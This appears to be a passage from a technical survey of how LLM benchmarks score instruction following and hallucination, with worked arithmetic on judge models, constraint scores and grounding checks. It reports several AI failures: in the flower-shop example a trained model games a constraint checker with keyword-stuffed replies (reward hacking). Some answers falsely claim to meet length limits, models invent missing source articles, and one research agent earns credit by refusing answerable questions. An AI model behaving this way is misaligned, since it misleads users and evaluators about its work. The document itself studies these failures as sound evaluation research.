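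GPT-4, acting as the judge model, gave the same verdict as the majority of the experts on 89 per cent of the questions, compared with 84 per cent for paid crowd workers. It cost about 19 dollars, compared with about 1,400 dollars for the experts. Its mistakes included simple counting errors, such as accepting a 17-character string as one of exactly 20 characters. When a prompt asked for an eviction notice and the model being tested only repeated the request, the judge still found that "the notice" included the tenant's name. It also found that a seven-day painting course gave a task and a difficulty level for every day, although the course had no difficulty levels. In all three cases the judge passed a requirement that the answer had failed, which raises the score.

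The choice of judge also affects scores, but it hardly affects how models rank. When Qin and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with a newer version of it, the scores of all six models in their main test fell by about 4 to 6 points, but the models stayed in the same order. Xu, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) found much the same with recent models in *ComplexIF*, a benchmark of conversations in which the user adds constraints as the exchange goes on and only the final reply counts. One part has 1,245 tasks with constraints from IFBench, which a program checks. The other has 1,471 tasks with requirements such as tone and audience, most of which a judge checks. Replacing one judge with another changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points and hardly affected the ranking. Xu and colleagues recommend using programs to check format constraints and, where a judge is necessary, paying more attention to the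 ranking than to the score.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on the program-checked part of ComplexIF, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the judged part. The second result needs some caution because Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the judged tasks and was one of the three judges. In addition, Xu and colleagues kept a task only if Claude Opus 4.6 met every requirement in at least one of up to eight attempts.

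### Per-constraint and all-constraint scores

Whoever does the checking, the evaluator still has to turn the verdicts into a score. Suppose a prompt has five constraints and a model meets each of them 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all five is

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59.

The same model therefore scores 90 per cent per constraint and 59 per cent on whole prompts. With ten constraints, the whole-prompt score would be 35 per cent. To meet all five constraints on 90 per cent of prompts, the model would have to meet each one about 98 per cent of the time.

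As with claims, independence between constraints is an assumption. A model with a per-constraint score of 90 per cent meets all five constraints on only 50 per cent of prompts if it never breaks two in the same answer, and on 90 per cent if it always breaks them together.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that real failures cluster. With three constraints, most models passed about a third as many tasks as with one, whether their single-constraint rate was 16 or 41 per cent. If failures were independent, a model with a rate of 41 per cent would pass about a sixth as many (0.41 × 0.41), and a model with a rate of 16 per cent about a fortieth as many. Some topics probably make every constraint easier to meet. Task selection may also have contributed, since it removed combinations that a strong model could not solve in eight attempts.

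Combining constraints is hard even for the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro met every constraint on 48.4 per cent of the program-checked tasks, and the average for the 14 models was 25.1 per cent. Forgetting does not seem to be the main reason for the failures, because ten-turn conversations were no harder than four-turn conversations, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones.

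Benchmarks use different names for the same two scores. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) explains that *FollowBench*, which adds constraints to a prompt one level at a time, and *AdvancedIF*, which uses expert-written rubrics, each have their own pair of names.

| Benchmark | Share of constraints met | Share of answers that meet every constraint |
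|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Instruction-level accuracy | Prompt-level accuracy |
| InFoBench | DRFR | (none) |
| FollowBench | Soft satisfaction rate | Hard satisfaction rate |
| AdvancedIF | Micro rubric pass rate | Overall pass rate |
| ComplexIF | Constraint-level pass rate | Task-level pass rate |

The scores in the middle column are calculated in different ways, so they are not quite interchangeable. InFoBench and AdvancedIF pool the constraints from all prompts, so prompts with more constraints count for more. FollowBench calculates the fraction of constraints each answer meets, then averages the fractions. If a model fails a prompt with one constraint and meets all nine constraints of another, the pooled score is 90 per cent, but the average of 0 and 100 per cent is 50 per cent.

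The all-constraint score is the right one to report when someone will use the answer as it stands. A program that expects valid JSON (a structured data format) with four named fields cannot use a reply with three of them, and a shopper with a firm budget gains little from a laptop that meets every requirement except the price. This score falls as constraints are added, so it should be reported with the number of constraints per prompt. The per-constraint score is more useful to a developer who wants to know what to fix, especially when broken down by constraint type. On InFoBench, for instance, all six models did worst on requirements about numbers and language. The per-constraint score is also better for comparing weak models, which may rarely meet every constraint, and for a user who can easily supply a missing item. Neither score reflects how much each constraint matters, so a missing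 link counts the same as an exceeded budget.

### What a high score can hide

A model can meet a constraint without following the instruction. Many answers contain no more than 300 words anyway, so a model will often meet a 300-word limit by chance. *DIAL* left the instruction out of the prompt and checked the replies as though it had been there, and five models still scored about 10 per cent on IFEval.

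*Harness-IF* (2026) examined the same problem in coding agents, models that write and edit software. It separated rules that match a model's default behavior from rules that go against it. All 12 agents scored lower on the second group than they did overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. If a company's house style differs from common practice, an agent is likely to follow it less reliably than its overall score would indicate.

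A more serious gap is that a program may check every constraint but not whether the reply does the task. In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples, the user asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The user also asks for at least 972 words, at least six highlighted passages, the word "interview" at least five times, and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The reply repeats only those five words, in bold, and never mentions flowers or prices. It asserts nothing, so it contains no hallucination. A reader would call it a complete failure to follow instructions, since the user mainly wanted the question answered.

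The model that wrote this reply learned to do this in training, when Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded it for each constraint that the program found satisfied. For one version of Tülu 3, this kind of training raised the IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and the IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but it lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. When they added a second reward for overall quality, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but IFEval came out at 86.1 and IFBench at 30, which erased much of the IFBench gain.

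Several evaluations include the task itself in the score. For a prompt that asks for a hotel questionnaire, InFoBench first asks whether the text is a questionnaire. *LIFT* (2026) scores requirements on content as well as format, and ties constraints to particular sections of the answer. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of models for Arabic, gives zero on IFEval to any reply that is incoherent, badly repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit constraints it meets. The flower-shop reply would get zero under that rule, but a fluent answer to a different question could still pass.

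None of these additions establishes that an answer is true. Suppose a user asks for three bullet points on sleep and memory, each naming a study and its year, and the model invents all three studies. A program finds three bullet points and three years. A judge that reads only the answer marks each bullet point as naming a study. The answer satisfies every constraint and scores 100 per cent on both measures, but its claim-level precision is zero. These scores would fall only if the evaluator also checked whether the studies exist, which requires looking them up, as in a grounding check.

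The published benchmarks contain similar cases. One IFBench constraint is to mention at least N different people's names, and invented names satisfy it. An IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where and in what year, in fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the number of words, so a reply with the wrong person, city and year would pass. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider truthfulness in InFoBench.

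A few constraints depend on facts. IFBench includes a request for the European capitals north of 45 degrees, sorted by latitude. If the checker tests the order, a model that misremembers a latitude will break the constraint even though it understood the instruction.

### Format errors in hallucination tests

Scores on some hallucination tests can also reflect instruction following, because they depend on the format of the reply. HaluEval, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether a model can recognize hallucinations in question answering, summaries and dialogue. The model reads a text and is told to reply YES or NO. A program searches the reply for those words, so a model that explains the error correctly but never writes YES can lose the point.

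In *From Misleading Queries to Accurate Answers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, counting a reply as failed if it contained both YES and NO or neither. They compared models given no further training with models given ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples) and models trained with their own three-stage method, which teaches a model to detect a misleading question, correct it and then answer it. The table gives the percentage of failed replies on HaluEval's summaries and on a set of misleading questions they made from HaluEval.

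| Model | Training | Summaries | Misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 13.67% | 5.67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.73% | 2.86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Three-stage method | 3.55% | 2.09% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 2.61% | 1.75% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.17% | 1.42% |
| Llama 3 8B | Three-stage method | 0.36% | 0.78% |

They present these figures as a measure of instruction following, which is reasonable, although the test covers only one very simple constraint. They do not state whether a failed reply also counts as a wrong answer in their accuracy scores. If it does, a model that is right in 70 per cent of its readable replies and fails to give a readable reply 13.67 per cent of the time would score

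0.70 × (1 − 0.1367) ≈ 0.60.

It would appear ten points worse at recognizing hallucinations only because of how it phrased its replies.

By the same arithmetic, format errors can explain only part of their results. The three-stage method raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on summaries from 27.2 to 57.4 per cent, a gain of about 30 points, while the share of failed replies fell by about 10 points. Even if all the additional readable replies were correct, they would account for only about a third of the gain. Format errors also don't explain the low starting score, since leaving out the failed replies would raise it only to 31.5 per cent, and random guessing would get about 50 per cent. For Llama 3 8B, the effect is negligible because its failure rate was already below 3 per cent.

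This evidence therefore suggests that small models are the most at risk, as are tests that require a more elaborate format than a single word. In a chess test, for example, the scoring program may be unable to read a move at all. The simplest precaution is to report the share of unreadable replies alongside the accuracy on the readable ones.

*MÖVE* grades 39 models on summarization, question answering, topic extraction and hallucination, but has no separate criterion for following instructions.

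## Errors that are both an invention and a broken constraint

Some constraints depend on facts outside the answer, such as whether a laptop costs under 800 dollars, whether an explorer was born in Spain, or whether every statement comes from a supplied document. An answer that breaks one of these constraints often also makes a false statement about it, so one sentence can count as a hallucination, an instruction-following failure, or both.

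Asking three questions about each factual constraint sorts these cases:

1. Does the answer claim to meet the constraint?
2. If so, does the reference support that claim?
3. Does the answer in fact meet the constraint?

An answer can break a constraint and also claim, without support, to have met it. The evaluator should count such an answer as both an instruction-following failure and a hallucination.

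| Constraint | Answer and facts | Claims to comply? | Claim supported? | Complies? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 800 dollars | "At 699 dollars, it fits your budget." The shop's page lists 1,049 dollars. | Yes | No | No | Both failures |
| Under 800 dollars | "At 749 dollars, it fits your budget." The page shows no price, but the shop does charge 749. | Yes | No | Yes | Hallucination only |
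| Born in Spain | "Magellan, who was born in Portugal but sailed for Spain." | No, admits the breach | (no claim) | No | Instruction-following failure only |
| Use only this document | "According to the document, the factory opened in 1987." The document gives no date, but 1987 is correct. | Yes | No | No | Both failures |

The answer about the laptop with no listed price counts as a hallucination only under the stricter rule, which requires support for every claim. The factory answer is both a hallucination and an instruction-following failure, even though the date is true, because the instruction makes the document the reference. Any claim from outside the document breaks that instruction, and attributing the claim to the document misstates what the document says. The answer "The document gives no date, but I believe it was 1987" would still have broken the instruction, but it would not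 have misrepresented the source.

The procedure covers only claims about compliance. A wrong price that leaves the laptop within budget belongs in the ordinary grounding check. If an out-of-date page lists 749 dollars but the shop now charges 829, the claim of compliance is grounded but the laptop is over budget. An evaluator who uses the same page to answer the last two questions will miss the broken constraint.

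An answer that breaks a constraint without saying so is harder to classify. Suppose it recommends the 1,049-dollar laptop without mentioning the price or the budget. The recommendation arguably implies that the laptop fits the budget. If evaluators count implied claims, every unacknowledged breach of a factual constraint is also a hallucination, and the two failures overlap by definition. If they count only explicit claims, a model can lower its hallucination rate by explaining less. Counting only explicit claims and reporting silent breaches separately seems the better compromise. This also distinguishes silent breaches from admitted ones, which matters because an admission lets users reject the item.

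Evaluators cannot treat an answer's statement that it met a constraint as evidence that it did. In *Logical AI OS* (2026), a program searched 233 answers for unprompted statements about their own length and found 29, of which 12 were true, 16 were false and one was uncheckable. One answer included a claim that it exceeded the required 501 characters but had only 438, so it contained both a broken constraint and a false statement about it. None of the answers included a statement that it was too short. A model can also follow a constraint that it cannot state. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on 900 dishes avoided five banned ingredients 90 per cent of the time on one measure, but could not list them when asked. After 20 examples of the correct list were added to its training, it still could not list them, and its compliance fell to 78 per cent.

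Separate questions also avoid a problem reported in *HalluClear* (2026), a study of agents that operate software from screenshots. Its subtypes of hallucination include both nonexistent screen elements and disregarded instructions. The subtypes often occur together, which makes the labels ambiguous.

### Intent hallucination and the missing-article test

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) uses the term "intent hallucination" for answers that depart from the request, whether or not their facts are right. It describes a query q as a set of constraints C(q). A model that hallucinates in this sense responds as if it had received a different set, Ĉ(q). This includes omission, where the model leaves out a constraint, and misinterpretation, where it responds to something the query did not contain.

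These categories describe how an answer departs from the request, not whether it contains a false claim. In one test query, Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for three European explorers who sailed round the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. GPT-4o listed Ferdinand Magellan and noted that he came from Portugal. They classify this as an omission, but the answer broke the birthplace constraint while correctly stating the disqualifying fact.

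The FAITHQA benchmark has 20,068 queries. The 5,000 omission queries consist of 3,000 factual questions, 1,000 requests for stories and 1,000 requests for poems, with up to four constraints in the easy version and more in the hard version. The other 15,068 queries test misinterpretation by leaving out a text the task requires. In 3,210 of them, the model has to judge how well a response answers a query in light of an article, but the query, response or article is missing. In the remaining 11,858, it has to summarize three articles or explain how they relate, but one article is missing. A good reply points out the missing text and either asks for it or declines the task. GPT-4 wrote the queries, and a judge model and human experts then checked them.

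Models often invented the missing text. In a breakdown by type of error, GPT-4o made up the third article in 81 to 95 per cent of the responses classified, depending on the topic. For five of the other six models, the figure was at least 79 per cent on every topic. Some responses presented the invented article as real, while others called it hypothetical before analysing it. Under the sorting procedure, only the first kind is a hallucination, although neither does what the user asked. Models also changed the task. When the query was missing, GPT-4o assessed whether the response summarized the article well, without being asked to.

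The results below come from random samples of 150 questions for each category and difficulty level. A perfect answer meets every constraint, and the score out of 10 is a weighted average explained in the next subsection. All the models date from 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

| Task | GPT-4o, perfect | GPT-4o, score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, perfect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score |
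|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 49% | 8.62 | 37% | 6.73 |
| Stories | 38% | 7.99 | 34% | 7.64 |
| Poems | 40% | 8.29 | 60% | 9.02 |
| Judging a response, one text missing | 9% | 5.73 | 29% | 5.92 |
| Relating three articles, one missing | 12% | 6.83 | 15% | 7.15 |
| Summarizing three articles, one missing | 6% | 7.60 | 9% | 7.87 |

GPT-4o gave a perfect answer to only 6 per cent of the summary queries but still averaged 7.60 out of 10. An answer can presumably earn most of the points by handling the two real articles properly, even if it invents the third. A reader who relied on such a summary would find the invention a much more serious fault than its score reflects.

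The missing-text results need some caution because they are not fully consistent. In the main results, Mistral 7B answers 23 per cent of the response-judging queries perfectly, but in a breakdown by topic and missing text (query, response or article), it never scores above 13 per cent.

Hao and colleagues also report that performance on factual questions consistently falls as constraints increase. It fell in 16 of their 21 comparisons between easy and hard queries, but Llama 3 70B did better on the hard questions about culture and history. The hard questions also cover more obscure subjects than the easy ones, so a lower score may reflect missing knowledge as well as the number of constraints.

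### A weighted constraint score

To grade the answers, Hao and colleagues have GPT-4o break each query into constraints and sort them by importance. Mandatory constraints cover location, time, subject and action, and have a weight of 3. Important constraints cover quantities and qualifiers, and have a weight of 2. Everything else, including exclusions, is optional and has a weight of 1. A judge model then decides whether the answer satisfies each constraint. If W(t) is the total weight of all the constraints and W(s) the weight of those the answer satisfies, then

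CONSTRAINT SCORE = 10 × W(s) / W(t).

The explorer query shows how the formula works. Suppose an answer names Magellan and two explorers who meet every condition:

| Constraint | Type | Weight | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorers | Subject | 3 | Yes |
| Sailed round the world | Action | 3 | Yes |
| Before the 18th century | Time | 3 | Yes |
| European | Qualifier | 2 | Yes |
| Three names | Quantity | 2 | Yes |
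| Not born in England or Portugal | Exclusion | 1 | No |

The answer scores 10 × 13/14 ≈ 9.3, which is strong adherence on Hao and colleagues' scale. But the birthplace condition concerns a location as well as an exclusion. If the model classifies it as mandatory, the total weight rises to 16 and the score falls to 10 × 13/16 ≈ 8.1, or partial satisfaction. The answer's category can therefore depend on how the model labels one constraint. The share of perfect answers doesn't depend on the weights, because an answer with any unmet constraint is not counted as perfect.

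The scoring prompt contains no outside evidence, so the score also depends on the judge's recall of facts such as a birthplace or the details of a voyage. Magellan died in the Philippines in 1521, before the voyage was complete. A judge that took this into account would also mark "sailed round the world" as unmet, lowering the score to 7.1 with the original weights.

To validate the score, Hao and colleagues had people grade 1,000 answers from the omission tasks. They compared these grades with the CONSTRAINT SCORE and with a simpler baseline, in which GPT-4o rated how well each answer addressed the query on a scale from 1 to 10. The mean squared error against the human grades was 0.50 for the CONSTRAINT SCORE and 4.72 for the baseline, which correspond to typical errors (their square roots) of about 0.7 and 2.2 points. On average, the CONSTRAINT SCORE was 0.47 points above the human grades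 and the baseline was 0.73 points below them.

This comparison favours the CONSTRAINT SCORE, because the human graders had to break each query into constraints and calculate the same score. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o can apply the procedure much as people do, but it doesn't show whether people would choose these weights on their own. The validation also leaves out the missing-text tasks, which are three-quarters of the benchmark and the part where inventions matter most. In a smaller check, replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3 as the judge left the ranking of the models almost unchanged.

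### Whether fact checks catch less as models grow

Hao and colleagues also conclude from the factual questions that fact-checking becomes less effective at finding models' intent hallucinations as the models get larger. If so, evaluators of the best models would gain little from grounding checks on this kind of question. The evidence is a column labelled "Fact", which they define as the percentage of failed answers that are factually accurate. A fact check cannot catch those answers, so a higher percentage means it misses a larger share of the failures.

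The larger models have lower figures. GPT-4o is below GPT-4o mini, and Llama 3 70B is below Llama 3 8B, in all six combinations of topic and difficulty. Averaging the six gives:

| Model | Answers that failed | Failed answers that were factually accurate | Failed answers a fact check could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 47% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 74% | 26% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43% | 79% | 21% |
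| Llama 3 8B | 54% | 90% | 10% |

The paper's own definition therefore implies the opposite of its stated conclusion, because fact checks would catch about twice as large a share of failures in the larger model of each pair as in the smaller one.

A labelling error could explain this. If the column gives the share of failed answers that contain a factual error, the conclusion follows from the numbers. The column's full name, "Factual Verifiable Hallucination Rate", fits that reading, but the paper gives the other definition twice, so this reading remains uncertain. The fact check also mixes the two failures, because the checking model tested for both factual inaccuracies and missing information that the query required. An answer with no false statements could therefore have failed because it was incomplete.

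Two pairs of models are weak evidence about the effect of size, especially as OpenAI has not disclosed how large GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are. Model family seems to matter at least as much as size, since GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B are each the smaller model in their pair, yet their averages differ by 17 points. The results do show that a fact check alone misses a substantial share of failures, because under either reading many failed answers were accurate and many others were inaccurate.

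### Wrong books and unmet conditions

An earlier benchmark, *KITAB* (Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023), separated these cases. Each query asks for all the books by a given author that meet one or two further conditions, such as Toni Morrison's books first published between 1970 and 1980. The benchmark has 12,989 queries about 611 authors. The conditions concern publication dates, the number of words in a title, its first or last letter, and whether it contains the name of a person or city.

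Each book in an answer falls into one of three groups: not by the author, by the author and meeting the condition, or by the author but not meeting it. Abdin and colleagues also score completeness, the share of the correct books that the answer includes, and count how many answers are entirely correct. The table shows GPT-4's results with one condition when the model worked from memory, first listed the author's books itself, or received a full list in the prompt.

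| | From memory | Own list first | Full list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not by the author | 26% | 33% | 0% |
| By the author, condition met | 51% | 49% | 78% |
| By the author, condition not met | 24% | 19% | 21% |
| Completeness | 24% | 26% | 70% |
| Entirely correct answers | 8% | 8% | 31% |

Abdin and colleagues avoid calling the books in the first row hallucinations, because a book may exist but be by somebody else. Proving that a title is invented would require a list of every book ever written, although they did find several titles that appeared nowhere in a web search. Whether the title exists matters little under the sorting procedure, because listing someone else's book as Morrison's both breaks the author constraint and makes a false claim. When a model listed the author's books before filtering them, it sometimes included wrong titles that happened to fit the condition, and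 these inventions made the answer appear to comply.

Supplying the full list removed almost all the wrong books, but about a fifth of the listed books still failed the condition. Among books by the author, the share failing the condition fell from about 32 per cent (24 out of 75) to about 21 per cent (21 out of 99). Abdin and colleagues' conclusion that the list does not help models satisfy constraints is therefore too strong. The three shares must add up to 100 per cent, so removing wrong books increases the combined share of the other two groups.

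The improvement also depended on the condition. With the full list, the share of books that failed a publication-date condition fell from 33 to 10 per cent. The share that failed a condition on the title's last letter rose from 54 to 69 per cent, roughly in line with the increase in the share of books by the right author. A missing fact can explain a wrong date, but GPT-4 was given the titles and still returned ones with the wrong last letter. Evaluators who want to know whether better retrieval will help should therefore report factual constraints separately from constraints on form.

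The scores are lenient because near matches count as correct titles and a title may be one word over or under the required length. The prompts also asked for a brief reason why each book met the condition, which is an explicit claim of compliance, but Abdin and colleagues scored only the final list. Checking the reasons would have shown how often GPT-4 misstated a date and how often it stated the date correctly but listed the book anyway.

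### Invented entries in travel plans

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats an invention as one kind of broken constraint. The benchmark has 1,225 requests for trips of three to seven days, and agents search a closed database of nearly four million flights, hotels, restaurants and other records. Users set "hard" constraints, including budget, room type and cuisine. Eight "commonsense" constraints apply to every plan. One of these, "within sandbox", requires every detail to come from the database, and Xie and colleagues call any detail from outside it a hallucination.

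TravelPlanner reports a pass rate for each constraint, so readers can separate the two kinds of failure. The combined commonsense score does not separate them, because a plan fails whether it invents a hotel or visits one restaurant twice. GPT-4 Turbo met every constraint on only 0.6 per cent of the 1,000 test requests when it had to collect the information itself. On the easy requests, 37.4 per cent of its plans stayed within the database and 10.1 per cent stayed within budget. These rates rose to 76.4 and 37.4 per cent when the prompt supplied the necessary information. Some inventions remained because the agent confused records, for instance by giving the outward and return flights the same number.

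The budget rate also partly reflects inventions. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) explains that checking a hard constraint is not meaningful when details of the plan are missing or invented. An invented hotel, for example, has no real price. If such plans count as budget failures, the 10.1 per cent that passed must all come from the 37.4 per cent without invented entries. At least 27 per cent of the plans that could be priced were then within budget (10.1/37.4), which is still poor but much better than the published figure. Reporting the pass rate among checkable plans would show this.

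Choi and colleagues later tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on similar requests with live web search, and reported a no-hallucination rate alongside the constraint scores. A plan counted as free of hallucination if all its details came from the search results and a judge model with its own search tool found them accurate. After each plan, the agent received feedback on any violations and tried again. With ReAct, a standard method in which an agent alternates between reasoning and using tools, 51.7 per cent of plans met every hard constraint at first and 67.2 per cent did after two rounds of feedback, while the no-hallucination rate stayed at 76 per cent. With ATLAS, their system of several cooperating agents, the share of plans meeting every hard constraint rose from 62.8 to 86.1 per cent, and the no-hallucination rate rose from 76.1 to 92.2 per cent.

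### Separate scores for research agents

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea of intent hallucination but scores it separately from invention. Its benchmark, DeepHalluBench, evaluates agents that search the web over many steps and write a report. "Fabrication" is the share of claims that none of the retrieved evidence supports. "Restriction neglect" is the share of the user's requirements that no step of the search addressed. For example, an agent asked to find full-time jobs might never search for full-time positions.

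| Research agent | Fabricated claims | Neglected restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 18.8% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 28.5% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 18.4% |

Of these five agents, OpenAI's neglected the fewest restrictions but fabricated the most claims. Salesforce's agent neglected nearly seven times as many restrictions but fabricated less. Grok fabricated slightly more than OpenAI's agent, but its interface does not show the planning steps needed to measure neglect. Zhan and colleagues reported the measures separately because they are too different to add together, and used an average only to select difficult queries.

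The rates do not describe ordinary use, because the 100 selected queries include 75 on which two other agents had hallucinated heavily. Neglect is also narrower here than breaking a constraint. An agent that searched for full-time jobs and then recommended a part-time one would have broken the constraint but not neglected it, since the search addressed it.

The other 25 queries update the missing-article test. Zhan and colleagues took questions with known answers and changed a detail, such as a date, so that nothing could satisfy all the conditions. Gemini's agent never reported that such a question had no answer. Salesforce's did so for 80 per cent of them, but it also reported "no answer" for 80 per cent of 25 comparable questions that did have answers, and answered none of those correctly. Its success came from refusing most questions of either kind. OpenAI's agent was correct on 28 per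 cent of each set.

*Intent Engine* (2026) applies a similar separation to software that converts plain-language requests for computing resources into machine-readable requirements. Here the request is the reference, so an invented requirement is both unsupported and a departure from what the user asked. The paper evaluates 716 requests and scores invented requirements separately from missing or incorrect values. Prompting a model without examples produced invented requirements at a rate of 0.30 and missing or incorrect values at a rate of 0.20. The proposed system reduced the first rate to 0.01 but the second only to 0.08.

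## Judging responsiveness first and grounding second

A grounding check alone rewards answers that say very little. FACTS Grounding, the Google DeepMind benchmark that became the Grounding test of the FACTS Leaderboard, therefore also uses judge models to decide whether an answer addresses the request. An answer that doesn't is ineligible and counts as inaccurate.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which appeared in December 2024. It has 1,719 prompts, about half of them public. As in the later version, each prompt combines a document and a user's request with a system instruction (a standing instruction for the whole exchange) to use only that document. The documents average about 2,500 tokens, with a limit of 32,000. Just over half of the prompts are medical or legal, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024). The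 researchers left out tasks that needed creativity, mathematics or complex reasoning, so a low score is more likely to reflect poor grounding than poor reasoning.

### What the eligibility check stops

In one of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, based on a research report full of statistics and case studies. The answer is that wind energy is "good because it's renewable and clean, but it has some challenges too". The report supports this answer, so it passes a grounding check. But it names no specific disadvantage, although the report probably covers some, such as cost, location and harm to wildlife. Another user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that the company "faced challenges".

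F1@K would penalize such short answers but would not detect a longer one that failed to address the request. The eligibility check compares the answer with the request.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judge both the eligibility and the grounding of an answer. To judge eligibility, each model lists the instructions in the request and ranks them by importance. It then decides whether the answer meets each one fully, partly or not at all, using another answer as a baseline, and reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. An answer is ineligible only if all three models find major issues.

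For grounding, the benchmark averages the three judges' verdicts. Let g(i, j) be 1 if judge j finds answer i grounded and 0 otherwise. Let e(i) be 0 if all three judges find answer i ineligible and 1 otherwise. For N answers,

score = (sum of all e(i) × g(i, j)) / 3N.

An answer that two of the three judges find grounded earns two-thirds of a point. It still earns two-thirds if two judges find major issues with its eligibility, but it earns nothing if all three do. The formula multiplies the verdicts, so their order doesn't affect the score. A reader also can't tell from the score whether a model lost points for inventing facts or for being evasive.

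The eligibility check does not measure whether an answer meets every constraint, since an answer that misses one of several may have only a "minor issue" and remain eligible. The judges also may not have seen some of the constraints. Jacovi and colleagues gave them the user's request without the document, because this worked better in their tests, and the wording suggests that the system instruction was left out too. In one example, the system instruction asks for headed sections with exactly three bullet points each, while the user asks only which famous economists the document mentions. If the judges saw only the user's request, they could not have checked whether the answer followed that format.

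### The effect on scores

Jacovi and colleagues report that disqualifying ineligible answers reduced scores by 1 to 5 per cent. The drops in their averages are slightly smaller, from 0.4 to 2.9 points across nine models, six of which are in the table. The results are from 2024, and newer models have replaced all of these models.

| Model | Grounding only | After disqualification | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
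| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 | 82.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 | 83.6 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7 | 80.0 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 79.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.8 | 1.0 |
| o1-preview | 62.1 | 61.7 | 0.4 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from first place to second. This matters little, because the top two models were within a point of each other both times and each score has a margin of error of nearly two points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o changed more, shrinking from 2.4 points to 0.6. Its lead in grounding came largely from answers that all three judges later found unresponsive.

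The drops count only answers that were grounded but ineligible, because ungrounded answers already scored zero. They therefore do not measure the share of all answers that failed to address the request.

### How often the judges are wrong

Jacovi and colleagues compared the judges' labels with human labels on separate sets of answers, and reported false positive and false negative rates. A false positive rate is the share of negative cases that a judge labels positive, so its meaning depends on which class is "positive". For grounding, they define the positive class as "accurate", meaning grounded, so a false positive is an ungrounded answer that the judge passed.

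They do not define the positive class for eligibility, but it must be the ineligible answers, so a false negative is an ineligible answer that the judge let through. The task's name, "eligible responses detection", suggests the opposite. But the false negative rates are 63, 74 and 81 per cent, so if eligible answers were the positive class, the judges would pass only 37, 26 and 19 per cent of them. Even if no two judges ever passed the same answer, these shares add up to 83 per cent (with rounding), so all three judges would reject at least 17 per cent of eligible answers, and almost certainly far more. This is hard to reconcile with scores that fell by less than three points.

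With both classes settled, the error rates for the prompts that Jacovi and colleagues chose are as follows.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers passed | Grounded answers rejected | Ineligible answers passed | Eligible answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% | 74% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% | 63% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% | 81% | 5% |

The three judges were poor at recognizing unresponsive answers. They were right 67 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent for a judge that passed everything, since the rates imply that a third of the 450 test answers were ineligible. Giving the judges the document as well as the request made them miss even more ineligible answers.

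Requiring all three judges to agree makes the check even more lenient. The panel can disqualify an answer only if GPT-4o rejects it, so it catches at most 19 per cent of ineligible answers. If the judges' errors were independent, it would catch about 2 per cent (0.37 × 0.26 × 0.19).

The true figure is probably well above 2 per cent, because judge models tend to agree even when they are wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three recent language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without explanation. On 84 verdicts where Jev was confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if their errors had been independent. Combining several judges' verdicts did not clearly improve on the best single judge. Averaging several judges' verdicts, as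 FACTS Grounding does, should reduce the bias of any one judge, but not errors they all share.

Jacovi and colleagues chose this leniency because they wanted the benchmark to concentrate on grounding and to remove only the worst answers. Requiring unanimity also means that the panel can wrongly disqualify at most 5 per cent of eligible answers. However, the leniency means that the drop in a model's score may greatly understate how often the model was unresponsive. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score dropped by 2.9 points. If every disqualification was correct and the panel caught 19 per cent of such cases, about 15 per cent of the model's answers were grounded but ineligible. This only illustrates the possible scale, because some disqualifications were surely mistaken and the test answers may not resemble the model's own.

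### How judging errors compress the scores

The grounding errors have a different effect, which is to make models look more alike. Let q be the share of a model's answers that are truly grounded, a the share of grounded answers that the judges pass, and u the share of ungrounded answers that they pass. Before any disqualification,

expected score = q × a + (1 − q) × u = u + q × (a − u).

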